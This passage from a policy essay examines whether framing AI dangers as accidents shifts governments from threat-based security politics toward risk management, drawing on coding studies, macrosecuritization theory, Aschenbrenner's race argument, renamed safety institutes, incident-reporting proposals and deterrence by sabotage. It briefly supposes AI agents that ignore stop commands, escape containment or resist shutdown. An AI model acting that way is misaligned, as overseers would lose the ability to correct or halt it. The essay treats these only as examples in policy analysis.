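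Humanity also has no government. A president who asks for more money for the army is speaking to voters who expect to benefit. If she slows her country's AI companies for the sake of humanity, she has to tell those voters that foreigners will benefit just as much and that she hopes other governments will slow their companies too. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore say that macrosecuritization depends on agreement among the major powers. According to Nathan Sears, rivalry among those powers is the main reason past attempts at it failed.

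An AI system that resisted human control could serve as the other that the accident framing lacks. If people saw it as a hostile mind, they would have someone to unite against, and humanity might become a more convincing "we". But that would bring back the enemy that the accident framing was supposed to remove, and would probably shift the discussion from risk towards threat. Campaigners may find that the warning that best unites people also makes emergency measures most attractive.

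### What twenty-five speech acts contain

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for both changes in American talk about AI. They work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which also supported the research. They chose 25 speech acts from US government institutions, from technical and scientific organizations and some influential individuals, and from the press, mainly CNN and the *New York Times*. The texts had to come from people with authority or influence, and they intended the search to include documents that did not fit the hypothesis.

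They then marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They took the first codes from securitization theory and added others after reading the texts once. They used software to count how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. "Security" appeared 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135 times, "threat" 383 times and "adversary" 255 times.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells could not classify a text by the word "risk" alone, because people who talk about enemies also talk about risks. They treated a text as threat-based if it combined security language with an adversary, military responses and urgency. They treated it as risk-based if it dealt with underlying causes and everyday dangers and proposed regulation and monitoring as remedies. "Regulation" appeared together with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" seven times and with "adversary" once.

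Another pattern in their counts, which they do not discuss, bears directly on accident framing. "Militarization" appeared together with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic". "Catastrophic" appeared most often with "control", 41 times. This would fit if people who fear catastrophe mostly worry about losing control of AI, while people who write about military AI mostly worry about rivals. The evidence is only suggestive, since a code as broad as "control" could also include export controls or control of a market.

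The main comparison is between the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

| Share of all codings in the document | Commission's interim report (2019) | Executive order (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

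The share for militarization was nearly seven times as high in the commission's report as in the executive order, and the share for regulation was about six times as high in the order. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also count 696 references to China in the commission's report, which they classify as threat-based. In the order, "risk" alone made up 42.24% of the codings.

They still do not regard the order as ordinary politics, because the Biden administration treated AI as exceptional compared with dangers that seem less severe and listed effects on national security among the things at stake. They found ordinary politics in only two of the 25 speech acts. One was a 2024 State Department statement that described no threat, no enemy and nothing in need of protection.

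Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells explain the pattern mainly by which part of government was speaking. Defence and security bodies present AI as a contest with adversaries because that is their job, while departments with regulatory tools present it as something to regulate. If so, one department could treat an AI accident as a risk while another treats the same accident as a threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also consider whether the party in power makes the difference, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and risk-based ones were more common under Biden. They leave this open, in part because an order that Trump signed in 2020 is more like the risk-based texts.

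They do not rule out that the codings reflect each document's type and subject. An executive order consists largely of instructions to agencies, so it is bound to contain a lot of regulation, and a commission on national security is bound to discuss the military. An even clearer case is *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which prepares background briefings for legislators. "Militarization" accounted for 43.7% of its codings, about four times the share in the commission's report. A calm account of military AI would also score highly on this code, so the percentage may reflect the report's subject more than its author's attitude.

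The sample is also small and ends in 2024, before Trump returned to office. It is entirely American, so it provides no evidence about how Chinese officials describe AI. More importantly, the codes record language, not what governments did. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say that the order's requirement for developers to report on the training and testing of their largest models could belong to normal politics, as similar rules do for drugs and aircraft. But Biden based that requirement on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War, and a count of the words "risk" and "regulation" would not reveal that legal basis.

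The study shows that a substantial amount of risk language about AI appeared alongside threat language at the top of the American government. It cannot show that accident framing led to this risk language, or that the risk language changed what anyone was allowed to do.

### Two warnings about humanity

Most of the technical and scientific texts took humanity as their referent object. Exceptions included *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner wants to protect the "free world" from rivals such as China. But the difference between texts that agree on who is in danger is more revealing.

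The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, produced statements in Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024. The Beijing statement warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells nevertheless classify all three statements as risk-based macrosecuritization, because the signatories want governments to manage AI through research and international rules, without extraordinary measures. The Beijing signatories thought such a programme "could mitigate most of the risks from AI" and let people enjoy AI's benefits.

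In the other text, a single sentence published in 2023, the Center for AI Safety wrote that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify it as threat-based macrosecuritization because its signatories speak of extinction, want urgent action, and compare AI with dangers that governments have met with exceptional measures.

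| Who is in danger | Threat-based | Risk-based |
|---|---|---|
| The nation | Commission's interim report | Executive order |
| Humanity | Extinction statement | Statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice |

This usefully separates the two changes that accident talk might bring, but the bottom row is less well supported than the top one. Corry says that riskification does not involve an existential threat to the referent object, whereas the scientists in Beijing said that AI might pose one. Their statement recommends the kind of action he associates with risk politics, but the danger it describes fits his account poorly. Mees and Surian's continuum handles the statement better, since they allow a risk to be existential as long as it is long-term and uncertain.

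The extinction statement is harder still to classify. It uses the words "mitigating" and "risk" and names no enemy. It compares AI to nuclear war, which may suggest bunkers and secret plans, but also to pandemics, which governments handle largely through vaccines and health ministries. Most importantly, it contains no plan, either to defend humanity or to govern the conditions that endanger it. Readers had to supply their own remedy, and those who already believed in emergency powers could supply those. Scientists who want risk politics would do better to say what they want governments to do in the same statement that warns of the risk.

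Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells may also identify macrosecuritization too readily. They report that even writers who reject talk of existential risk present humanity as the threatened referent object, and quote one who wants "appropriate regulations" for the real risks of AI instead of fictional ones. But the quoted sentence mentions the public and policymakers, not the survival of humanity, and a writer can want AI regulated without presenting humanity as the object under threat.

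### What permanent precaution costs

Even where accident framing turns a threat into a risk, the result may be unpleasant. Mees and Surian quote Diez and colleagues, who expect climate risk to produce "a less extreme but permanent or indefinite state of emergency". Unlike an emergency, which is supposed to end, a risk is never quite over, so a government can always find a reason for one more precaution.

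*Governing terrorism through risk* (Aradau and van Munster, 2007) describes how far the management of risk extended after the attacks of September 2001. Its history begins with insurance, which it presents as an answer to the poverty that persisted in France after the Revolution had made people equal before the law. Insurance then spread to other problems, including factory accidents, which had raised divisive questions about who was responsible and whether employers were exploiting their workers. Insurance avoided these questions by treating accidents as inherent in work. Injured workers received compensation and no longer had to sue or protest.

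That is a fairly exact precedent for the modest version of the accident framing. Insurance made accidents manageable by dropping the question of injustice. It worked because insurers could estimate how often people would be hurt and how much compensating them would cost. A company whose AI agents occasionally ruin a shipment could be insured in much the same way.

Precaution is for dangers that defeat this arithmetic because the damage would be irreversible and nobody knows how likely it is. Aradau and van Munster trace it to German environmental law of the 1970s and find four ideas in its later use against terrorism:

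- No level of risk is acceptable.
- Officials should plan for the worst case.
- The damage would be serious and irreversible.
- Those who seem dangerous must prove that they are harmless.

Tony Blair, defending the invasion of Iraq in 2004, asked his critics "would you prefer us to act, even if it turns out to be wrong?" Once the imagined loss is large enough, the answer is obviously yes, and weak evidence is no longer a reason not to act. The British government held terrorism suspects without trial, and Aradau and van Munster argue that it hardly mattered whether the evidence was substantial or a pair of boots that a man had given to Chechen rebels.

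Precaution also widened surveillance. An official report on the London bombings of July 2005 found nothing that had set the four attackers apart beforehand. If dangerous people look like everybody else, the precautionary answer is to watch everybody. Aradau and van Munster give stop-and-search powers, biometric identifiers and identity cards as examples. They observe that urgent decisions and dull routine went together, which weakens the hope that routine will replace emergency.

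The catastrophic version of the accident framing has both features that invite precaution, because a loss of control might be irreversible and no one has a reliable estimate of its probability. If a small group could one day build a dangerous system with ordinary equipment, officials who wanted zero risk would have to watch a great many people. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of mass surveillance to detect and prevent the development of destructive technologies. They place it at the far end of securitization, but the case for it requires only a sufficiently frightening accident and many people who might cause one, not a foreign enemy.

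They also say that constant talk of risk can make insecurity seem normal and lead people to police themselves. An engineer who fears that unusual experiments will attract inspectors may stop running them, including those that would have revealed a fault.

### Trade-offs and cooperation

One weakness of the comparison with terrorism is that terrorists are enemies. The worst measures in Aradau and van Munster's account, such as war and indefinite detention, fell on people whom governments suspected of wanting to kill. Precaution against accidents falls mainly on products and the companies that make them. Requiring a prisoner to prove that he is harmless is unjust, but drug companies normally have to prove that their pills are safe. Requiring the same of the developer of a powerful AI model would be expensive and perhaps annoying, but no one would lose their liberty.

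Policy doesn't have to aim for zero risk either. Risks come in degrees, so people can compare them, and reducing one often increases another. If a hospital stops using an AI system to prioritize patients, it eliminates the system's mistakes, but the delays and mistakes of tired nurses may return. Jessica Stern uses this point to answer worst-case thinking in *Precaution against Terrorism*. She wants officials to assess all the risks a precaution would change, including those it would increase, before they adopt it.

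Stern also points out that the United States had a way to review and reject precautionary measures in health and environmental policy, but not in counterterrorism and national security. It therefore matters a great deal which agency handles AI risk. If a health or transport regulator proposes to ban a class of AI systems, another part of government can ask whether the ban would do more harm than good, but there may be nobody in a position to ask this if an intelligence agency proposes the same ban in the same risk language.

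Risk language is also easier to share with a rival. A Chinese official can sign a statement about systems that no one knows how to control, but not one that describes China as the threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that risk-based approaches suit international agreements better because they acknowledge serious dangers without keeping everyone in a state of alarm. They hope that governments will eventually absorb AI risks into conventional policymaking, which would make riskification a stage on the way to ordinary politics.

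Corry's description of permanent programmes suggests that the stage could last a long time. An agency with a guaranteed budget and a duty to imagine disasters has little reason to decide its work is done. AI risk would become ordinary politics only when legislators could openly decide that a safety margin was too expensive and cut it, as they might for a bridge. People who believe the accident could kill everyone will be reluctant to allow such a cut, and their reluctance seems reasonable.

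Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say that cooperation would require trust between governments and open, standardized ways of managing risk. Two governments could sign the same statement about uncontrollable AI and still disagree about whose laboratories to inspect first. Each might sincerely believe that the risk was shared but that the other was more likely to cause the accident.

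## The case that national security absorbs accident talk

A government that thinks an AI disaster is most likely to start in a rival's laboratory has a reason to get ahead of that laboratory. It can accept everything scientists say about uncontrollable AI, repeat it publicly, and conclude that its own engineers must finish first because it considers them more careful. National security absorbs accident talk when governments continue to warn of accidents but use those warnings to justify outpacing a rival or taking other national-security measures.

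People who expect national security to absorb accident talk can point out that most appeals to protect humanity have lost to appeals to protect the nation. They can also cite developments since 2024. The former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner used accident talk to argue for an American lead, two governments renamed their AI safety institutes and focused them more on security, and a researcher justified incident reporting as a defence against threats to the nation.

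### Humanity against the nation

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, wrote his dissertation on why states so rarely take extraordinary action against dangers that could end civilization. He defended it at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles 2023). The abstract, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, begins with the premise that, without a world government, the fate of macrosecuritization depends on the great powers.

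Two ways of describing the danger compete within each great power. Humanity securitization presents everyone's survival as at stake, which makes it easier for rivals to agree. National securitization presents the nation's survival as at stake, usually against a named rival. When national securitization prevails, fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the danger itself, and each power protects its own position first.

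Sears argues that three things influence which description wins: how stable the distribution of power between states is, what domestic groups want and how much power they have over the officials who decide, and what political leaders believe about threats. If China is catching up quickly in AI, American defence companies have easy access to the White House, and the president already thinks of AI as a weapon, Sears would expect a scientist who warns that AI endangers everyone to lose the argument, however good her evidence.

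Sears compared ten attempts to present something as a threat to all of humanity. Futerman, who builds on Sears's work, counts four as at least partly successful: nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the ozone hole. The other six concerned the international control of atomic energy, global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence, the climate emergency and biodiversity loss.

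Sears studied three cases in detail. One was the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946. Leading scientists supported it, and the United States proposed a version, the Baruch Plan, in 1946. But the United States already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union would not stop trying to build its own until the Americans gave up theirs. Another was the negotiation that produced the Biological Weapons Convention, which ran from 1968 to 1972.

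The third was AI from 2014 onwards. Sears counted it as a failure because the great powers had not agreed that AI threatened humanity and required extraordinary action. He finished before the best-known attempts to warn governments about AI, such as the extinction statement of 2023, and before the Biden administration's executive order.

### What the successes have in common

If four of ten attempts at least partly succeeded, great powers do not always put the nation first. The ozone hole is the clearest success. The gases that damaged the ozone layer were useful in refrigerators and spray cans, but a country that gave them up lost only some money and no military advantage. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase them out on a timetable, which is closer to ordinary regulation than to emergency rule. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to treat AI accidents as a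 shared problem, but AI does offer a military advantage, which makes agreement harder.

Nuclear non-proliferation succeeded partly because it suited the great powers. Those that already had nuclear weapons kept them while agreeing that others should not get any. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to his colleague, Belfield (2023) asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success at all, since the Soviet Union cheated and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

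Belfield also thinks Sears should have considered a success, the control of anti-ballistic missiles. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. They were declared enemies and the weapons mattered enormously, but each could defend the limits as good for its own security. National securitization makes agreement harder, but evidently not impossible.

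These cases suggest another explanation for the pattern Sears found. If leaders believe that a technology will decide wars, they will probably both talk about it as a matter of national security and refuse to give it up. The talk would then result from the technology's military value rather than cause the failure. Sears's theory allows for this, because it includes leaders' beliefs and the balance of power. But this explanation would limit what the accident framing can achieve, because persuading officials to say "accident" more often would change little while they still thought that AI wins wars.

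An obvious objection is that Sears builds his result into his definition. He counts an attempt as a failure when it does not produce a response from states "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger", so failures leave humanity in danger by definition. Futerman concedes that the definition is slippery, since governments might deal with a danger effectively without accepting that it threatens humanity's survival.

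The objection does not apply to the most important claim here, that national securitization causes the failures. That claim could be false, so it is not true by definition, but it could still become circular in practice. If a historian infers that the national description won in Moscow in 1946 from the fact that the Soviet Union went on to build a bomb, she cannot then use that description to explain the bomb. To avoid this, she would have to work out from speeches and memos which description was winning before she looked at what the state did.

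Other scholars explain the same failures differently. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, argue that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has yet succeeded, a harsher judgment than Futerman's, and that existing explanations are ad hoc. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that nuclear powers protect their self-image even when doing so makes them less secure. On that account, a state might refuse to disarm because it can't imagine itself as anything but a nuclear power.

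*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) puts more weight on timing. When the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it endangered humanity. Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea, according to the author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had built their defences around the bomb, and getting rid of it had become very difficult. The author thinks the same might happen with AI. If so, accident framing is most likely to succeed early, before armies and economies depend on AI, though the evidence for the danger is also weakest then.

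Appeals to humanity can also be self-serving. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) respond to an earlier paper by Sears by asking whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalize power. Sears himself asked who defines "humanity" and for what ends. Chinese officials would ask the same if Washington said it had to control all advanced AI for everyone's sake.

### Security as a daily routine

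Sears, like the Copenhagen School, focuses mostly on how powerful people describe a danger. The Paris School, a group of scholars associated with the political sociologist Didier Bigo, focuses more on the routine work of security professionals. Police officers, border guards, intelligence analysts and private contractors keep databases, compile profiles and rank people by risk. In the Paris School's view, they can make something a security issue by applying these tools to it, even if no minister declares an emergency. Its usual example is migration. A border agency that checks every visa application against a list of terrorism suspects treats migrants as possible terrorists.

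If the Paris School is right, describing AI in technical terms does not take it out of security politics. Evaluations, thresholds and incident reports sound much calmer than a speech about survival, but security professionals use them too. Suppose a scheduling agent at a port ignores a command to stop. A transport official records this to find the fault and warn other ports, while an intelligence analyst records it in the same words because the agent came from a foreign company and the fault may be useful. The wording of the record does not show which kind of politics it belongs to.

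The argument can also go too far. If routine expert work is enough to make something a security issue, then lift inspections are a security issue too, and the concept no longer distinguishes anything. The distinction depends on who receives the form, what they may do with it and whether anyone outside can object. The third of the four questions, about who handles the issue, is therefore more important than it seemed when the evidence was mostly speeches.

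### The accident as a reason to lead

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls his position "AGI realism". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most mental work as well as people can. His position has three principles: governments should treat superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as a national-security issue, the United States has to stay in front, and everyone must avoid botching the job. The third principle is accident talk. Aschenbrenner accepts that a superintelligent system could escape control, but he thinks researchers can solve the problem if they have enough time.

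He expects an American lead to provide that time. If the United States is only a month or two ahead of China, it won't have time to stop and check its work. If it is a year or two ahead, it has "a reasonable margin to get safety right", and could spend six extra months on safety research at the most dangerous moment, for example. A more frightening accident makes this margin more valuable and strengthens the reason to race, so a reader could agree with every warning from the scientists in Beijing and still conclude that the United States should race.

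Futerman applies Sears's theory in his critique of the essay. He counts 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger that AI itself poses to everyone. Such counts are crude, but Aschenbrenner also says he worries most about a theft rather than an accident. He fears that China or another adversary will steal the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, just before AI starts to improve itself very quickly.

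Futerman's most important objection is that a government in this state of mind would not spend its lead on safety. After telling the country for years that second place meant ruin, officials would have to announce, with victory in sight, that there was time to slow down. The precedents are discouraging. The United States started the Manhattan Project because it feared a German bomb, and carried on after the German effort had failed. During the Cold War, American leaders worried about a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that did not exist.

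He also thinks the race could start a war. Aschenbrenner suggests that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage even over countries with nuclear weapons. If China's leaders believed that, they would have a reason to attack before the Americans built it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which calls a race to superintelligence self-defeating, also lists reasons a state defending its national security might prefer to strike first. It adds that spies can exploit error, ideology, bribery or extortion, so a government could not count on keeping such a project secret.

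Aschenbrenner's margin may also be smaller than he hopes. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. A benchmark gap does not measure a lead in months, but a lead that others can close this quickly is a poor basis for planning six months of safety research.

Aschenbrenner can reasonably reply that if China will race whatever the United States does, an America that holds back loses the margin and the danger remains. Futerman answers that nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither side has to surrender a weapon it already owns, which was the difficulty in 1946. Both sides also have an interest in preserving the nuclear balance. The disagreement depends on how China would behave if Washington did not present AI as a race for survival. Futerman thinks *Situational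 Awareness* makes that harder to find out, because an influential essay that describes a race as inevitable helps to start one.

### What companies told the White House

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Much of his evidence comes from companies' replies to the White House's request in early 2025 for ideas for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state laws might weaken national security. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models.

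Anthropic's submission was more mixed. The company supported American dominance and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but it also wanted federal agencies to be able to test any powerful AI system quickly. It justified both the faster deployment and the safety testing on national-security grounds.

Some of this language echoes the government's question, which was how to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". A company that wants something from an official usually repeats the official's words. The race argument is also older than today's fears about AI accidents. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate appearance included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The argument doesn't depend on accidents, and executives can use it against almost any rule, whether on competition, privacy or safety.

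A better example of absorption in Abiri's article is Dario Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security from AI within two or three years. He also argued that an American pause would hand power to adversaries with different values. A senator who accepted both claims would be more worried about AI but less willing to slow it down.

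Abiri sees a comparable pattern in Beijing, where officials dropped blanket licensing from their 2023 rules on generative AI but kept security assessments and strict content controls. He concludes that the Regulation Sacrifice fails as security policy. Without rules, he argues, countries will race to deploy systems that none of them can control. Accident risk returns here as an argument against racing, but he still has to present it as advice on protecting the nation.

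### New names for the safety institutes

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks and commit crimes. It also announced a new team on criminal misuse. In June the US Department of Commerce replaced its AI Safety Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department told CAISI to test AI for capabilities that might threaten national security and to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries.

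*Position* (2026), a paper about whether tests can verify the safety claims that governments now demand, lists these changes alongside the names of the international AI summits. The 2023 summit at Bletchley was named for "Safety", the 2025 summit in Paris for "Action" and the 2026 summit in Delhi for "Impact". According to *Position*, each change had its own cause, but together they moved public attention away from checking for catastrophic risks before companies release their models.

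Part of this is absorption, and part looks more like neglect. The words "Innovation" and "Impact" shift attention away from accidents without making them a security matter. The British case fits absorption better, because the institute kept its work on dangerous AI and gained a security rationale for it.

Even there, the new word, "security", is ambiguous. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says the meaning of "AI security" has shifted in recent years and now covers protecting model weights from thieves, testing whether models help hackers, and containing AI agents that may themselves be malicious. Only some recent usage extends it to national security strategy. An engineer who builds a secure container for an agent that might try to escape is working on loss of control, the catastrophic version of the accident framing, and can do so without considering rivalry with China.

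The answers to the four questions are mixed. The nation has become more prominent as the thing in danger, and the American announcement mentions adversaries. But both bodies still belong to civilian departments, and testing models is an ordinary measure. The names alone would be weak evidence of a successful securitization.

Secrecy would be stronger evidence than a new name that national security is absorbing accident talk. *High vs. Low AGI* argues that securitization becomes easier when governments move advanced AI development into classified programmes, because fewer people then have the experience to contradict an official claim. If a renamed institute publishes its test results, outsiders can judge how dangerous a model is, but if it sends them only to intelligence agencies, outsiders have to trust the agencies.

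### Incident reports as national defence

Arnold and Toner wanted the federal government to collect reports of AI accidents as it does for aviation. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, borrows from the same aviation system but justifies his proposal on national security grounds. His proposal shows that an accident-prevention scheme can be adapted to serve national security with few changes.

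Ortega begins with a new category, the "security-critical" sector, in which the worst case could kill thousands of people within months. He includes nuclear power, aviation, dangerous biological research and the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). He cites the September 11 attacks, but most of his examples are accidents, including Chernobyl, the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet laboratory that killed 68 people, and the 1977 runway collision of two airliners at Tenerife that killed 583. It is hard to see the Tenerife collision as a threat to any nation's security.

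The scheme has three stages. Before a company releases a frontier system, it writes a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the system does not pose such a threat. The company might claim, for example, that the system cannot help someone without cyber expertise attack the electricity grid. An incident is any event that weakens one of these claims. If the company discovers that someone is using the system to attack a substation, it must tell a government agency within 24 hours.

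The agency coordinates the emergency response. In an extreme case, such as an AI-designed pathogen, it could ask other parts of government to speed up vaccine production, order social distancing or use emergency powers. Afterwards it investigates the root cause, with access to the company's documents and system, and can require every relevant company to improve its procedures.

Much of this is good safety practice. The definition of an incident includes near misses, as it does in the nuclear industry. Ortega mentions an American plant that had to report in 2024 that a backup containment structure had been inoperable for eight hours, although nothing suggested that a meltdown was imminent. He also includes loss of control among the threats, so an accident with no enemy behind it would count.

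The security label narrows the scheme, though. Ortega deliberately limits it to the most extreme threats, partly to spare companies unnecessary work. He finds the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, which includes violations of human rights, too broad for his purpose. His agency would probably never hear about a program that sends innocent people to prison, or the phone app in Arnold and Toner's scenario that misses skin cancers on dark skin, yet these are the failures that ordinary people are most likely to recognize as accidents.

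He also acknowledges that a company required to report every event that undermines its claims has a reason to claim as little as possible. He suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

The scheme is still a proposal, and most of it stays within normal rules. But it would give detailed knowledge of AI failures to officials whose stated purpose is to counter threats, and the public would learn from it only what those officials chose to publish.

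### How safe is safe enough

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that the damage has already reached the standards themselves. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry. They compare today's AI companies with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found modern risk analysis.

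Starr asked how much risk a society would accept in return for a technology's benefits. Engineers could estimate how likely a reactor was to kill people, but in a democracy the public and its representatives had to decide how many deaths were too many. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers now express many such limits as numbers. For example, at the strictest of four common safety levels, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

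Khlaaf and West find nothing comparable in AI companies' safety frameworks. A company may promise that its model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" without saying what counts as a catastrophe or how small the chance must be. They accuse the industry of "safety revisionism", meaning that it gives established terms weaker meanings. For instance, a traditional safety case argues that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting, but AI companies write safety cases for models that people may use for almost anything. Ortega's national security case, which adapts the AI version, has the same problem.

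The supposed race with China makes the weaker standards easier to defend, because speed seems worth the risk. Khlaaf and West reply that an army that relies on untested AI makes itself easier to attack. They quote Vice President Vance's remark that the future of AI will be won by building things like reliable power plants, not by "hand-wringing about safety", and point out that safety engineering makes power plants reliable.

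They think talk of existential risk and talk of China both encourage people to argue about hypothetical superintelligence and neglect the failures of the systems that armies are buying now. This criticism is unfair to people who worry about loss of control and also want strict testing. Starr's numerical limits are also hard to apply to the catastrophic version of the accident framing, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a loss of control is.

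Still, their main complaint applies equally to the catastrophic and modest versions. If a company says its system might kill millions of people, someone other than the company should decide what chance of that is acceptable.

### What a security mandate can pay for

One can accept all this without being very worried. Defence ministries have money, secure buildings, and the attention of presidents. If calling the work "security" persuades a government to fund tests of whether AI systems obey their operators, those tests will find the same faults as they would if they were called "safety" tests. In July 2025, five months after its change of name, the British institute announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control. It would have had little reason to do this if security had completely absorbed accident talk there.

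Starr's career supports this reply, although Khlaaf and West recount it for a different purpose. He helped develop the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, thought Truman had been right to use it, and worked out his methods during a real arms race. Despite the rivalry, the United States set safety limits for civilian nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, while the Cold War continued, the nuclear regulator placed at least two of its own staff at every plant.

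But those rules came from a civilian regulator and applied to power stations. They are evidence that a country can keep strict standards for one part of a technology while racing to develop another. With AI, the same company may sell the same model to a hospital and an army, so separating civilian and military uses would be much harder.

Critics of racing use security arguments too. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the United States can recognize the risk of war without abandoning its national interests. Abiri argues that weak rules leave a country less secure, as do Khlaaf and West. One could take this as proof of how completely national security dominates the discussion. It also shows that concern for the nation's survival can lead to restraint, as it did for the negotiators of the missile treaty.

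A new name, a larger budget or more frequent mention of safety in speeches would fit absorption and useful adoption equally well. A more informative test would be whether the work would still make sense without a rival. Testing whether an agent accepts shutdown would still make sense, but a programme to match China's supply of chips would not. Other useful evidence would be whether an institute publishes the failures of its own country's models as readily as those of foreign ones, and whether it investigates accidents that involved no attacker or foreign power.

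The most telling evidence would be a decision to give up a competitive advantage for safety. Suppose that an American model fails a test for loss of control while a Chinese competitor is three months behind. If security officials hold the model back until its makers have fixed the fault, the accident argument has changed what the government does. If they approve it because the competitor is so close, the test has had no effect. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on officials holding the model back and knowing that they are ahead, but the missile gap suggests that they might be ahead and not believe it.

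## The case for keeping AI a security issue, and its critics

Even if accident framing could return AI to ordinary politics, that might be bad. Wæver usually preferred desecuritization, as have many scholars since, but he had in mind governments that used the word "security" to silence people. A government can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real threat to everyone's survival as a routine matter. Some writers want AI to stay a security issue for this reason, though they disagree about whose security is at stake.

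### Protecting humanity or the nation

In his 2020 article *Existential Security*, Sears argued that security policy should protect humanity as a whole. He was concerned with human-made threats that could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. Belfield's tribute, *Nathan Sears*, includes artificial general intelligence among these threats, alongside nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. Sears thought the two existing approaches to security policy were inadequate, since human security focuses on individuals and national security on states. He also feared that treating threats to humanity as national security issues could make them worse.

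His alternative, existential security, keeps the Copenhagen School's logic but changes what needs protecting, making humanity's survival the aim of security policy. Hobson and Corry read him as wanting the security label to give these dangers more importance and urgency in political decisions. Judging by the cases he studied later, ordinary politics fails to get the great powers to restrain themselves, which would require each to give up something it would rather keep. Lewis-Jones, who has since developed the idea, wants those powers to restore a "common security" arrangement.

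In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI systems as threats to national security, and they consider superintelligence "inescapably" a national security matter. Their strategy combines the fear of extinction with the fear of rivalry with China. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement of 2023, and Eric Schmidt chaired the commission whose 2019 report presented AI as a contest with China.

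They reject three other policies:

- Leaving developers alone would let terrorists obtain systems that help them make biological weapons.
- A voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the very capabilities it would forbid, and because nobody could verify that the other side had stopped.
- A single American project to build superintelligence would alarm China, which could find the site by satellite and attack it before the project succeeded.

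Their own plan relies on deterrence. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. The rivals have a reason to do so whether or not they expect the state to control the superintelligence it builds, because the state could use a controllable one against them, and an uncontrollable one would endanger everyone. The possible steps range from spying to tampering with a model's training, open cyberattacks and, at the extreme, missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers.

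Futerman gives the example of a government that bombs its neighbour's power plant because the smoke is killing people, which would seem mad. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to consider something similar when the danger is an AI accident, even if the system's makers intend no harm. This accident framing is much harsher than Aschenbrenner's, because it makes a possible accident a reason to attack.

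Sabotage would also make it harder to believe that a real accident was an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which helps a saboteur to hide. The same unpredictability means that a bug can look like sabotage. When a cooling pump fails in a Chinese data centre, the engineers will have to consider whether the Americans broke it. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to know the other's steps of escalation, to prevent such misreadings, but that is difficult to combine with attacks that leave few traces.

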